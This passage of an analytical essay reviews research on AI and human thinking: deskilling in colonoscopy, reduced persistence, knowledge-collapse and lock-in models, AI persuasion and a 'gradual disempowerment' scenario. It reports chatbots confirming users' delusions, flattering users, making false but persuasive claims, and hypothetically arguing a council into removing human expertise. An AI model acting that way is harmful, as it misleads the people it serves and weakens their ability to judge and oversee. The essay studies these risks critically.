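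The study did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI or not, so something else that changed over those six months may explain the lower detection rate. The most obvious possibility is a change in the patients. Those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma that younger patients had, so a shift towards younger patients would have lowered the rate by itself. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower after AI arrived. They could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded, and according to the press release on Scimex, a science news site, they pointed out the limits of an observational study.

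It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. A doctor used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may look less hard when it is switched off, just as a driver with a parking sensor may stop looking over her shoulder. Budzyń and colleagues were careful to write of a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour". If the doctors had only become less watchful, a warning might have restored their detection rate within days, but they would have needed practice if their eye for adenomas had got worse. Comparing the months before and after doesn't show which of these happened.

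A colonoscopy study by Okumura and others is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure, so the Polish figures don't establish a general rule about experts and AI.

The patients may also have gained overall. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas when they use AI, so a hospital that always used it could prevent more cancers even if its doctors lost some unaided skill. The loss would matter if the system failed, or if the hospital relied on doctors to catch what the system missed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrow visual skill. The ability to weigh evidence or set a town's budget might fade more slowly or faster, and no study of comparable quality has followed experienced judges, officials or scientists through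 the same change.

### Having the skill but not using it

Gutoreva and colleagues warned of "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave (2026) use the same phrase in the full title of their working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which is about people who follow wrong answers from AI. Wrong answers help researchers tell who is copying the AI, because when the AI is right, people who copy it and people who work out the problem themselves give the same answer.

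Suppose 70 people out of 100 can solve a puzzle alone. If an AI offers a similar group the wrong answer, and only 50 get the puzzle right, about 20 people had the ability to solve it and didn't use it. Some of them may have been reasonable to trust the AI. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, checking every answer wastes a lot of effort, though people who don't check will occasionally accept a wrong one. An experiment that plants many wrong answers puts people in a situation they rarely meet elsewhere. To judge how much harm their trust does, we need to know how often the AI fails in practice and how much harm those failures cause.

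The effects of letting AI do the thinking can also last after the AI is gone, at least briefly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans who signed up online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solution to each problem, so participants could type "answer?" and get it. After five to twelve problems, the AI was removed without warning and everyone was given three more. Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button.

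The wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting the correct answers and the skips that Liu and colleagues report.

| Final three problems | Group | Correct | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment | AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
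| Reading comprehension | AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In each experiment, about half of the gap in correct answers comes from AI users skipping more questions. People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill is unlikely to explain any of the gap. The AI users may have given more wrong answers because they missed the practice the other group had just had. Their extra skips look like disuse, since they could have tried those questions and chose not to.

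The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed about a quarter of the participants without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The exclusion rates were almost equal, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems also shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though this was the largest of the three experiments.

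Most of the harm in the second experiment fell on the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for the few who had access to the AI but didn't use it. Those few also did better than the group that never had access, who solved 77%. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more determined to begin with. If so, some of those who asked for answers were probably less determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the first short test didn't differ significantly. This difference in determination may explain part of the gap in final scores.

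Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle with a problem alone may also not learn what they are capable of. Both seem plausible, but participants may simply have had little reason to continue. They earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and some may have been annoyed that the experimenters had just taken away a tool that made the work easy. A student in an exam or a doctor with a patient has much better reasons to keep trying.

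The most famous study in this field is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), from MIT. It used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to study people writing essays with and without an AI assistant, and it popularised the phrase "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples. Goedecke thinks its design resembles that of Shen and Tamkin's experiment and has the same doubts about what such studies prove. Low brain activity during a task also suggests only that someone is doing less of the task, and it would take a later test without AI to show whether their ability has declined.

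### What people hand over in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people surrender their judgement when nobody has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?*, the paper that predicted competition from human-AI teams, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when it came out in January 2026. The other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

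Sharma and his co-authors count a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, if her value judgements aren't really hers, or if her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. They had one of Anthropic's models rate each conversation, from none to severe, for three things:

- **Distorted beliefs.** In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, for example about a government plot.
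- **Distorted value judgements.** Users asked Claude to decide who was right or wrong, often in a relationship, and accepted its verdict.
- **Distorted actions.** Users had Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, which they then seemed to send word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use.

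About one in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

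In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. They stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training models only to please users in the short term could therefore make the problem worse. In a test with invented prompts, Anthropic's own preference model, which scores possible replies during training, did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

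The share of rated conversations with these signs also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and his co-authors couldn't say why. People may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started rating it. As the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may also have complained about them less often, so that other conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

All these figures depend on data that only Anthropic can see and on ratings by Anthropic's own model. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe". The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time. The paper publishes its prompts, which other companies could use to produce comparable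 figures.

The low rates are less reassuring about Ghost-H than they look. The study measures what happens to people in a conversation, not their abilities, so it can't show whether a man who has Claude write all his love letters could still write good ones himself. More importantly, it mostly leaves out cases where people delegate to an AI that does the work well. A first filter removed conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. An engineer who let Claude do all her calculations and accepted every one unread would probably not appear in the figures. Most people in Ghost-H would be in her position, with true beliefs, sound advice and nothing to regret.

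### Calculators and satellite navigation

People have given up many skills to machines without obvious harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device. She now reaches her destination more reliably than before. Sharma and his co-authors don't think she has lost any power, because the skill wasn't part of seeing the world accurately or acting on her values.

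She can also tell when the device is wrong without knowing astronomy, for example if it directs her into a lake. Many of AI's answers are harder to check without the skill needed to produce them. A patient can't see that a scan has been misread, and a programmer who can't debug may not discover a fault in her code until it causes damage. Losing a skill is fairly safe when people can judge the result some other way, and this is probably a better guide than whether the skill is old or difficult.

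Calculators raise a different problem because some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that one could leave fractions to a machine, but argue that children who never master them will struggle with algebra. An adult who forgets long division has already benefited from learning it. Schools have generally kept teaching arithmetic and decided when pupils may use calculators. They could do the same with AI, but it is harder to find exercises that AI can't do, and pupils can use it at home for every subject.

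Earlier fears about technology also turned out to be exaggerated. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers on harms from screens, smartphones, AI and other digital technology. It cites some work that links satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory and search engines to faster forgetting, but also broad reviews which conclude that digital media's overall effect on mental performance is often trivial and that fears of "digital dementia" are vastly overstated. One popular claim is that having a smartphone nearby impairs people's memory even if they don't touch it, but this effect often disappears once researchers correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

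Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harms and didn't grade the quality of the studies, so their collection can't show whether technology does more harm than good. It does show that research on AI is young, since only 21 of the 584 papers that report data concern AI and the rest concern older technology. Those 21 rely heavily on people's own reports about their thinking, and almost all the people studied are adults or university students. The review's search ended in August 2025, before most of the experiments of 2026, but the biggest gap is still research on children. The Turkish trial is one of the few good studies of anyone under 18.

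Earlier scares about technology proved overstated, which is a reason to expect that some claims about AI are overstated too. It is a weaker reason to expect no harm, because older devices took over a narrow task or competed for people's attention. Žnidarič and colleagues hypothesize that AI may instead affect critical thinking and other higher mental abilities.

### From months of use to generations

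The Polish doctors had used AI for three months at most when the study ended. The Turkish students had six hours of lessons, Shen and Tamkin's programmers had about an hour, and Liu's participants had 15 minutes. Capable chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with them.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but they say they don't know whether the effects would last until the next day, or whether daily use would strengthen or weaken them. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse for some time afterwards, which at least suggests that missed learning doesn't return by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the length of a study made no statistically significant difference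 to AI's effect on students. This doesn't support the idea that harm builds up with use, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the technology is too new for any of those studies to have been very long.

Nothing in the Turkish trial suggests that each generation would learn 17% less than the one that taught it, which would leave the fourth knowing less than half of what people know today. The students' teachers still knew the mathematics, the textbooks were no worse than before, and the students who practised alone learned as usual. Losses would multiply only if the people who had failed to learn became the teachers and nobody noticed in time to change the lessons. KunYuan's fear about a generation with nothing to compare itself with depends on both happening, and no experiment on individuals can test whether they would.

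Experiments may also understate the danger because their participants lived in a society where mathematics and programming were still worth learning. If AI did all the important work, students would have less reason to learn, regardless of how a chatbot affected a single lesson. But people don't learn things only because they are useful. Chess players still study for years, often with programs that no human can beat. A Ghost-H society might contain many people like them, although a hobby that attracts a talented minority is a poor replacement for compulsory schooling.

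Of the three effects, never learning matters most over generations. Disuse can end as soon as people decide to think for themselves, and an expert's lost skill affects only that expert and the people who rely on her. But every child starts without these skills, and a society that stops teaching one will lose it when the last people who have it die. The experimental evidence is also strongest for this effect. In randomised trials, both schoolchildren and programmers learned less when AI did the exercise for them. The evidence that experts lose skills is weaker because it rests mainly on one disputed comparison in one medical procedure.

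Ghost-H could begin without people losing any ability, but losing it would matter if the town's residents later wanted to make their own decisions again. They could start right away if the town had a hundred retired accountants, but if no one had learned accounting for fifty years, they would first have to ask the AI to teach them. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey is some evidence that it could.

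## What happens to shared knowledge when fewer people work things out for themselves?

An AI system could teach the town accounting again only if the subject had survived in some usable form. Knowledge often survives because people who solve their own problems leave behind something others can use. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracing a rare fault mainly wants to get her own system running again. If she posts an explanation on a public forum, other programmers can use it for years, but she gains very little from the post.

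Suppose someone can trace a fault herself or ask AI. Tracing it costs her $200 more in lost time, but her explanation would save 500 other people $2 each. Asking AI makes sense for her, but she saves $200 while the others miss out on $1,000. Economists call this an externality, because the effect falls on people who have no part in the decision. But if those 500 people could get the answer from AI too, they would lose nothing. So the harm depends on whether AI can supply new knowledge or only repeat what people have already written.

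Programmers seem to be posting less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona and others on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case programmers are still thinking, but outsiders can't learn from them, though an AI developer might if it trains its models on the chats.

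### The knowledge-collapse model

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model, without data, to study how far shared knowledge could decline when fewer people work things out for themselves. They divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how infections spread, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge concerns one situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds slightly to general medical knowledge. "Knowledge collapse" happens when people do so little of this work that the community's general knowledge wears away.

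Everyone in the model has to estimate two unknown quantities, one that is the same for the whole community and one that is specific to them. An estimate succeeds if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. The shared quantity drifts at random, so old knowledge goes out of date, much as medical knowledge does when a new disease appears. In slightly simplified notation, these are the main variables:

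| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | The effort a person puts into learning |
| X | The stock of general knowledge, or how precisely the community can estimate the shared quantity |
| Y | How precisely a person can estimate the quantity specific to her |
| A | The precision of AI's advice about her situation |
| n | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| s | How fast general knowledge goes out of date |
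| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means a smaller likely error. A person's knowledge of her own situation is a sum:

Y = y₀ + j·e + A

Here y₀ is what she would know without trying, and j is how much each unit of effort teaches her. Her effort and AI's advice simply add up, so one can replace the other. Her payoff is

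v·P(X) + w·P(X)·P(Y) − e<sup>α</sup>/α

P is the probability that an estimate of a given precision succeeds, v is the value of general knowledge alone, and w is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the burden of her effort. Context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a doctor who doesn't understand disease can't treat a patient, however well she has observed the symptoms.

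She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

w·P(X)·j·p(Y) = e<sup>α−1</sup>

In this equation, p(Y) is how much her chance of success rises when Y rises slightly. Greater general knowledge makes the left side larger, so she tries harder. Better AI advice raises Y to a level where extra precision improves her chance of success less, so she tries less hard. The equation has no term for what her effort teaches everyone else. She ignores that effect because one person adds too little to shared knowledge to change her own payoff.

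The stock then changes from one period to the next:

next X = 1 / (1/(X + k·n·e) + s)

The new symbol, k, is the general knowledge that each unit of effort produces. Suppose s is 1/30 and X is 10. If people's combined effort adds 5, the stock rises to 15 and drift brings it back to 10, so it stays level over time. If AI leads people to try less and they add only 2, the stock falls to about 8.6 in the next period. If they kept adding 2, it would eventually settle at about 6.8. In the model, they would add even less as the stock fell, because effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

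Whether the decline ever stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Halving an already small stock of knowledge reduces the effort needed to maintain it by three quarters and the reward for effort by about 29%. The elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward falls by 1%. If ε is 4, effort also falls by three quarters, so people still do just enough to maintain the smaller stock. If ε is 6, effort falls by seven eighths and the stock keeps shrinking.

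A community with ε above 4 can therefore end up with plenty of general knowledge or with none. It settles at the high level if it starts with more than a certain amount, and loses all of its general knowledge if it starts with less. More accurate AI raises the starting amount it needs. Beyond a critical accuracy, the community loses all of its general knowledge however much it starts with. A small improvement in AI past that point could cause a very large loss, though the loss would take time.

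With ε below 4 there is no such trap, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, which approaches zero as the AI's accuracy grows without limit. In both cases welfare may rise at first as AI improves, but it eventually falls. Pooling knowledge among more people always helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. In a very large community, each tenfold increase in n raises the critical accuracy by about the same amount.

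Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in a cohort is identical, makes one choice about effort and is then replaced by the next cohort. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the model's stability results. A grandmother who learned a subject before AI arrived could teach it to a child who would otherwise have little reason to study it. This would probably slow a decline in shared knowledge, but it would stop one only if enough grandchildren learned the subject well enough to teach it.

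### How much would people cut back?

Nobody has measured the elasticity the trap depends on. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap in the evidence and expect the answer to differ between fields. Doctors and lawyers have to protect their licences and reputations and avoid lawsuits, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. Someone who only wants a working spreadsheet has no such reason to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues agree about doctors, because compulsory years of medical training keep their effort from falling too far. General knowledge could therefore collapse in some fields and survive in others, and an economy-wide average would not show the difference.

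An elasticity of 4 is high compared with most labour economics estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are below 1. But giving up a puzzle and asking a chatbot is much easier than giving up paid work, so those estimates don't rule out a strong response.

To measure the response, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams, firms or regions that adopt AI at different times and counting what their members contribute to public forums and shared documents. They admit that this would measure contributions rather than effort, and only in the short run. It would also need to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since they think the second group matters more for collapse. They define elasticity as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to the reward for learning, so an estimate of their elasticity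 couldn't be compared directly with that threshold.

People may also spend the time they save on harder problems. A programmer who no longer answers beginners' questions might write a library of code that thousands of people use. Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would fail outright if this happened systematically. AI can also make it easier for people to share what they have learned, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In the model, this raises k. If people made half as much effort but AI doubled the general knowledge that each unit of effort produced, the stock would stay the same.

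Kallel and El Louadi think the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI's advice will get worse as the general knowledge behind it declines. But that prediction comes from their simplified version of the model. In the original equations, the quality of AI's advice, A, stays the same however little general knowledge is left, so people keep getting excellent personal advice that they can no longer use. The prediction is still plausible for systems that learn only from people, but less so for systems that can run experiments and make their own discoveries.

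### Knowledge that grows while nobody holds it

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi consider its weakest assumption. Their main counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are new, and any biologist can use them. AI can also generate reliable new knowledge when a computer can check the result, as with a formal mathematical proof.

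Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model. They add a fixed amount m, which AI contributes in every period:

next X = 1 / (1/(X + k·n·e + m) + s)

General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, but it still falls as personal advice improves, because better advice discourages people from learning. Kallel and El Louadi instead let AI's contribution grow as AI gets more accurate. In their version, general knowledge can rise with each improvement, as long as AI's contribution grows by more than people's shrinks.

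In the earlier numerical example, people had to add 5 in every period to keep the stock at 10. If AI added 5 instead, they could stop learning altogether and the stock would still be 10. If AI added 100, the stock would rise to about 24, not far below the maximum of 30 that drift allows. In the model, the community would then know far more than it had before AI, although none of its members had worked anything out. This objection weakens the prediction of knowledge collapse more than any other, but it also describes how a Ghost-H society could keep making discoveries.

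X doesn't show who holds the knowledge, because everyone in the model can use all of it. Suppose an AI system discovers that a common drug harms patients with a certain gene and updates every hospital's prescribing software overnight. Patients benefit even if no doctor ever hears about the discovery. The example also casts doubt on the assumption that advice about a patient is useless to people who lack general knowledge. A patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to benefit from the right pill. If AI holds and combines both kinds of knowledge, people can do well without either.

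Books have always kept knowledge outside people's heads, but they only store conclusions and pass them on. Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI can also do the reasoning that leads to those conclusions. For example, a medical library is of little use without someone who can read it and apply it to a patient, but an AI system can do both.

People might also lose access to recorded knowledge. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents could act as archivists, reorganising stores of knowledge and so influencing which parts people can still find and understand. The discovery about the drug might be in a database that was technically public but arranged for other AI systems to read. Doctors could then check the hospital's death rates, but not the reasons for its prescriptions. They might notice a disastrous error but fail to notice that a drug worked slightly worse than an alternative they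 didn't know about.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest, more hopefully, that human knowledge may change in kind. They distinguish knowing facts, having skills, understanding causes and judging what one knows. Recalling facts is easiest for AI to replace, while framing problems and evaluating a machine's answers are hardest. People could therefore forget many facts and still become better judges. In a model with a single stock of general knowledge, only the loss would appear. But the improvement would require that people kept using their judgement and that AI still depended on it.

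### When AI repeats people's beliefs back to them

Shared knowledge can also go wrong without shrinking. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which AI learns beliefs from people, repeats them to people, and then learns them again. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a certain diet prevents colds. A later version, trained partly on conversations like his, tells him the same thing. He takes this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot is repeating what it learned from users like him. Qiu and colleagues call this "lock-in" if the belief becomes too firmly established to reverse.

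In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors, and shares an overall estimate with the AI. The AI combines these estimates and reports back to everyone. It gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its report a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. The group becomes locked into a false answer if

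(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

Each time information travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by the number of people times the two weights. With 100 people and weights of 0.1 in both directions, that product is exactly 1. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, so after ten round trips the first measurements count about a million times over. New measurements keep arriving, but they carry too little weight to correct the early errors, and everyone becomes confident of a wrong answer. With weights of 0.05 the product is 0.25, so repeated information loses weight on each trip and the group finds the truth.

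λ₁ would probably shrink as N grew, making the condition harder to meet than it looks when millions of people use the same AI system. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight in a large group, and that a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, it would give each a weight of 1/(N − 1). The left side would then equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. People in the model also don't realise that the AI has learned from them. If they did, they could discount what it told them.

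Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models in place of people. A hundred agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano, began with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population would benefit young people. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what all of them believed. On each of the four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the agents received no new evidence and heard only a summary of one another's opinions. The movement to an extreme is more surprising, but it may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano handles summaries more than how people would behave.

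Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5. They also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. Each time, the trend in diversity turned downward, as one would expect if newer models had learned more of what users already thought.

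When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say that something else may have changed around the same dates. Diversity of concepts is also an indirect measure of belief. A woman who stops asking ChatGPT about religion hasn't necessarily changed her faith, and two people can hold opposite views on the same few topics. A randomised trial would be more convincing, and AI companies are in the best position to run one.

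How quickly an AI system updates may matter as much as how much people trust it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back. Some ways of weighting its training data improve what people learn across a wide range of conditions if the system updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. Several systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting modelled, but replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. A world in which a few companies' models answer most questions looks more like the global system.

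People may express a narrower range of ideas even if none of those ideas is false. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues say this happens when many people rely on similar models. They distinguish it from another effect, in which chatbots that flatter their users harden individual beliefs. Both could happen at once, and a country's newspapers and speeches might come to sound alike while its citizens became more stubborn in private. The researchers partly blame the methods developers use to make models safe and pleasing, so better versions of those methods could reduce the problem.

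Institutions may also learn less from what people write. Officials who ask for public comments on a new rule have often taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its sender knows and cares about the subject. If AI writes every letter, officials can no longer tell from the letters who does, even if every letter is honest. And because plausible text takes much less work to produce than to check, they could receive more information than ever and learn less from it. According to an estimate that Marchal and colleagues cite, AI already writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

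An older worry about feedback was that it would damage the AI models themselves. In 2024 Shumailov and others found that models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerated, gradually losing the rarer kinds of data, a problem that became known as "model collapse". Later work cited by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggests that AI-generated text can usefully supplement human data, but that training only on it can make models worse. Developers can therefore probably prevent model collapse by keeping human data and adding synthetic data to it. Knowledge collapse is harder to prevent this way, because a practising accountant's expertise cannot be stored indefinitely as old text can.

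### AI that persuades better than people

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 30 researchers, identifies three main ways in which AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. The researchers argue that each probably strengthens the others. For example, someone who is out of practice at checking claims may be easier to persuade, and what she then writes may help train the next model. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason and learn, but that this won't happen by default. Some of the 30 also worked on the lock-in study or the main recent study of persuasion, so they are partly assessing their own evidence.

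That study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. They could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

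| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still didn't match the AI. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words.

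Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI probably wins by supplying more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across the groups they tested, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five.

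False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. This is a bad sign for public debate, in which people are supposed to find the truth by testing one another's arguments. If the side that makes more claims tends to win whether or not they are true, the quality of anyone's reasoning matters less, and whoever builds or instructs the AI has more influence over how accurate public beliefs are. AI persuasion could also leave people better informed, since some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

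In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the political studies, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect. The study can't show whether repeated persuasion would last longer, because participants didn't talk to the same system every day for years,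 as many chatbot users may do.

Persuasion matters most before a society reaches Ghost-H, while people's opinions still affect what happens. A town council might have to decide whether to keep its last accountant. The AI supplier's system could produce several dozen arguments for dismissing her, while she offers five good ones against it. If the system persuades the councillors, they might change their minds within a year, but she could be gone by then.

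## What would people still supply in such a world?

People in Ghost-H could still supply attention, data and approval, which companies and governments need today and which don't have to involve much thought. If a town council dismisses its last accountant, nobody in the town works out the budget any more, but residents still spend their evenings looking at screens and leave records of nearly everything they do, and the councillors still sign what the AI system sends them. They might keep some power this way, because people who can withhold something others need can bargain with it.

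### Attention

Many search engines, video sites and social networks earn most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. Suppose a woman sees 40 advertisements in an hour of scrolling and clicks on 1% of them. If advertisers pay $0.50 per click, the site earns an average of 20 cents from an hour of her time. Advertisers can afford this if one click in 20 leads to a sale with a profit of $15, because each click is then worth 75 cents to them.

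The site earns more if she stays longer, so it puts at the top the posts she is most likely to react to. A model predicts the chance of each reaction, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 15. A careful post about the school roof, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.25. An insulting post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.65, so she sees it first. Real systems use many more predictions, and some also use surveys about which posts users found worthwhile. But the site earns the same 20 cents whether she thinks about what she reads or forgets it at once.

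People's attention is valuable mainly because they have money. Meta reported that Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2023, but less than $6 per user in the Asia-Pacific region. The main reason is probably how much users can spend, though North Americans may also use the site more. Political campaigns pay for attention too, and they concentrate on people whose votes could decide an election.

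In the comfortable form of Ghost-H, people might live on government payments funded by taxes on AI companies. Suppose the companies pay $100 million in tax and the residents spend it all on the companies' products, which cost $60 million to make. The companies get their $100 million back, but they are still $60 million worse off than with no tax and no customers. Each company has a reason to advertise to win a larger share of what residents spend. But as a group, the companies have no commercial reason to support the payments that make the residents' attention valuable.

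People's attention could lose its value even while they had money. If an AI delegate chose a resident's groceries, sellers would have to persuade the delegate, and it wouldn't matter to them what the resident looked at.

People can withdraw their attention, but one person's hour is worth only 20 cents to the site. If a million people who usually spent two hours a day there stayed away for a day, the site would lose $400,000. A boycott can therefore hurt a company as long as advertisers want to reach the people who join it. But people usually organise boycotts online, where a ranking formula may determine who sees the call to join.

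### Text, ratings and behaviour

AI developers use several kinds of data from people. A language model first learns from text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers then often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the first model. Systems can also learn from behaviour, such as what people buy, where they drive and when they stop watching a film.

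These kinds of data differ in how much thought they require. Someone who writes a good explanation of a software fault has to understand the fault, and a model trained on her explanation can pick up some of her reasoning. Someone who compares two answers has to make a judgement, though it may take only seconds. Behaviour need not involve any reasoning, because the system needs only a reliable link between what people do and what it predicts. If a hundred phones slow down on the same bridge, a navigation app can infer a traffic jam, even if no driver knows what caused it.

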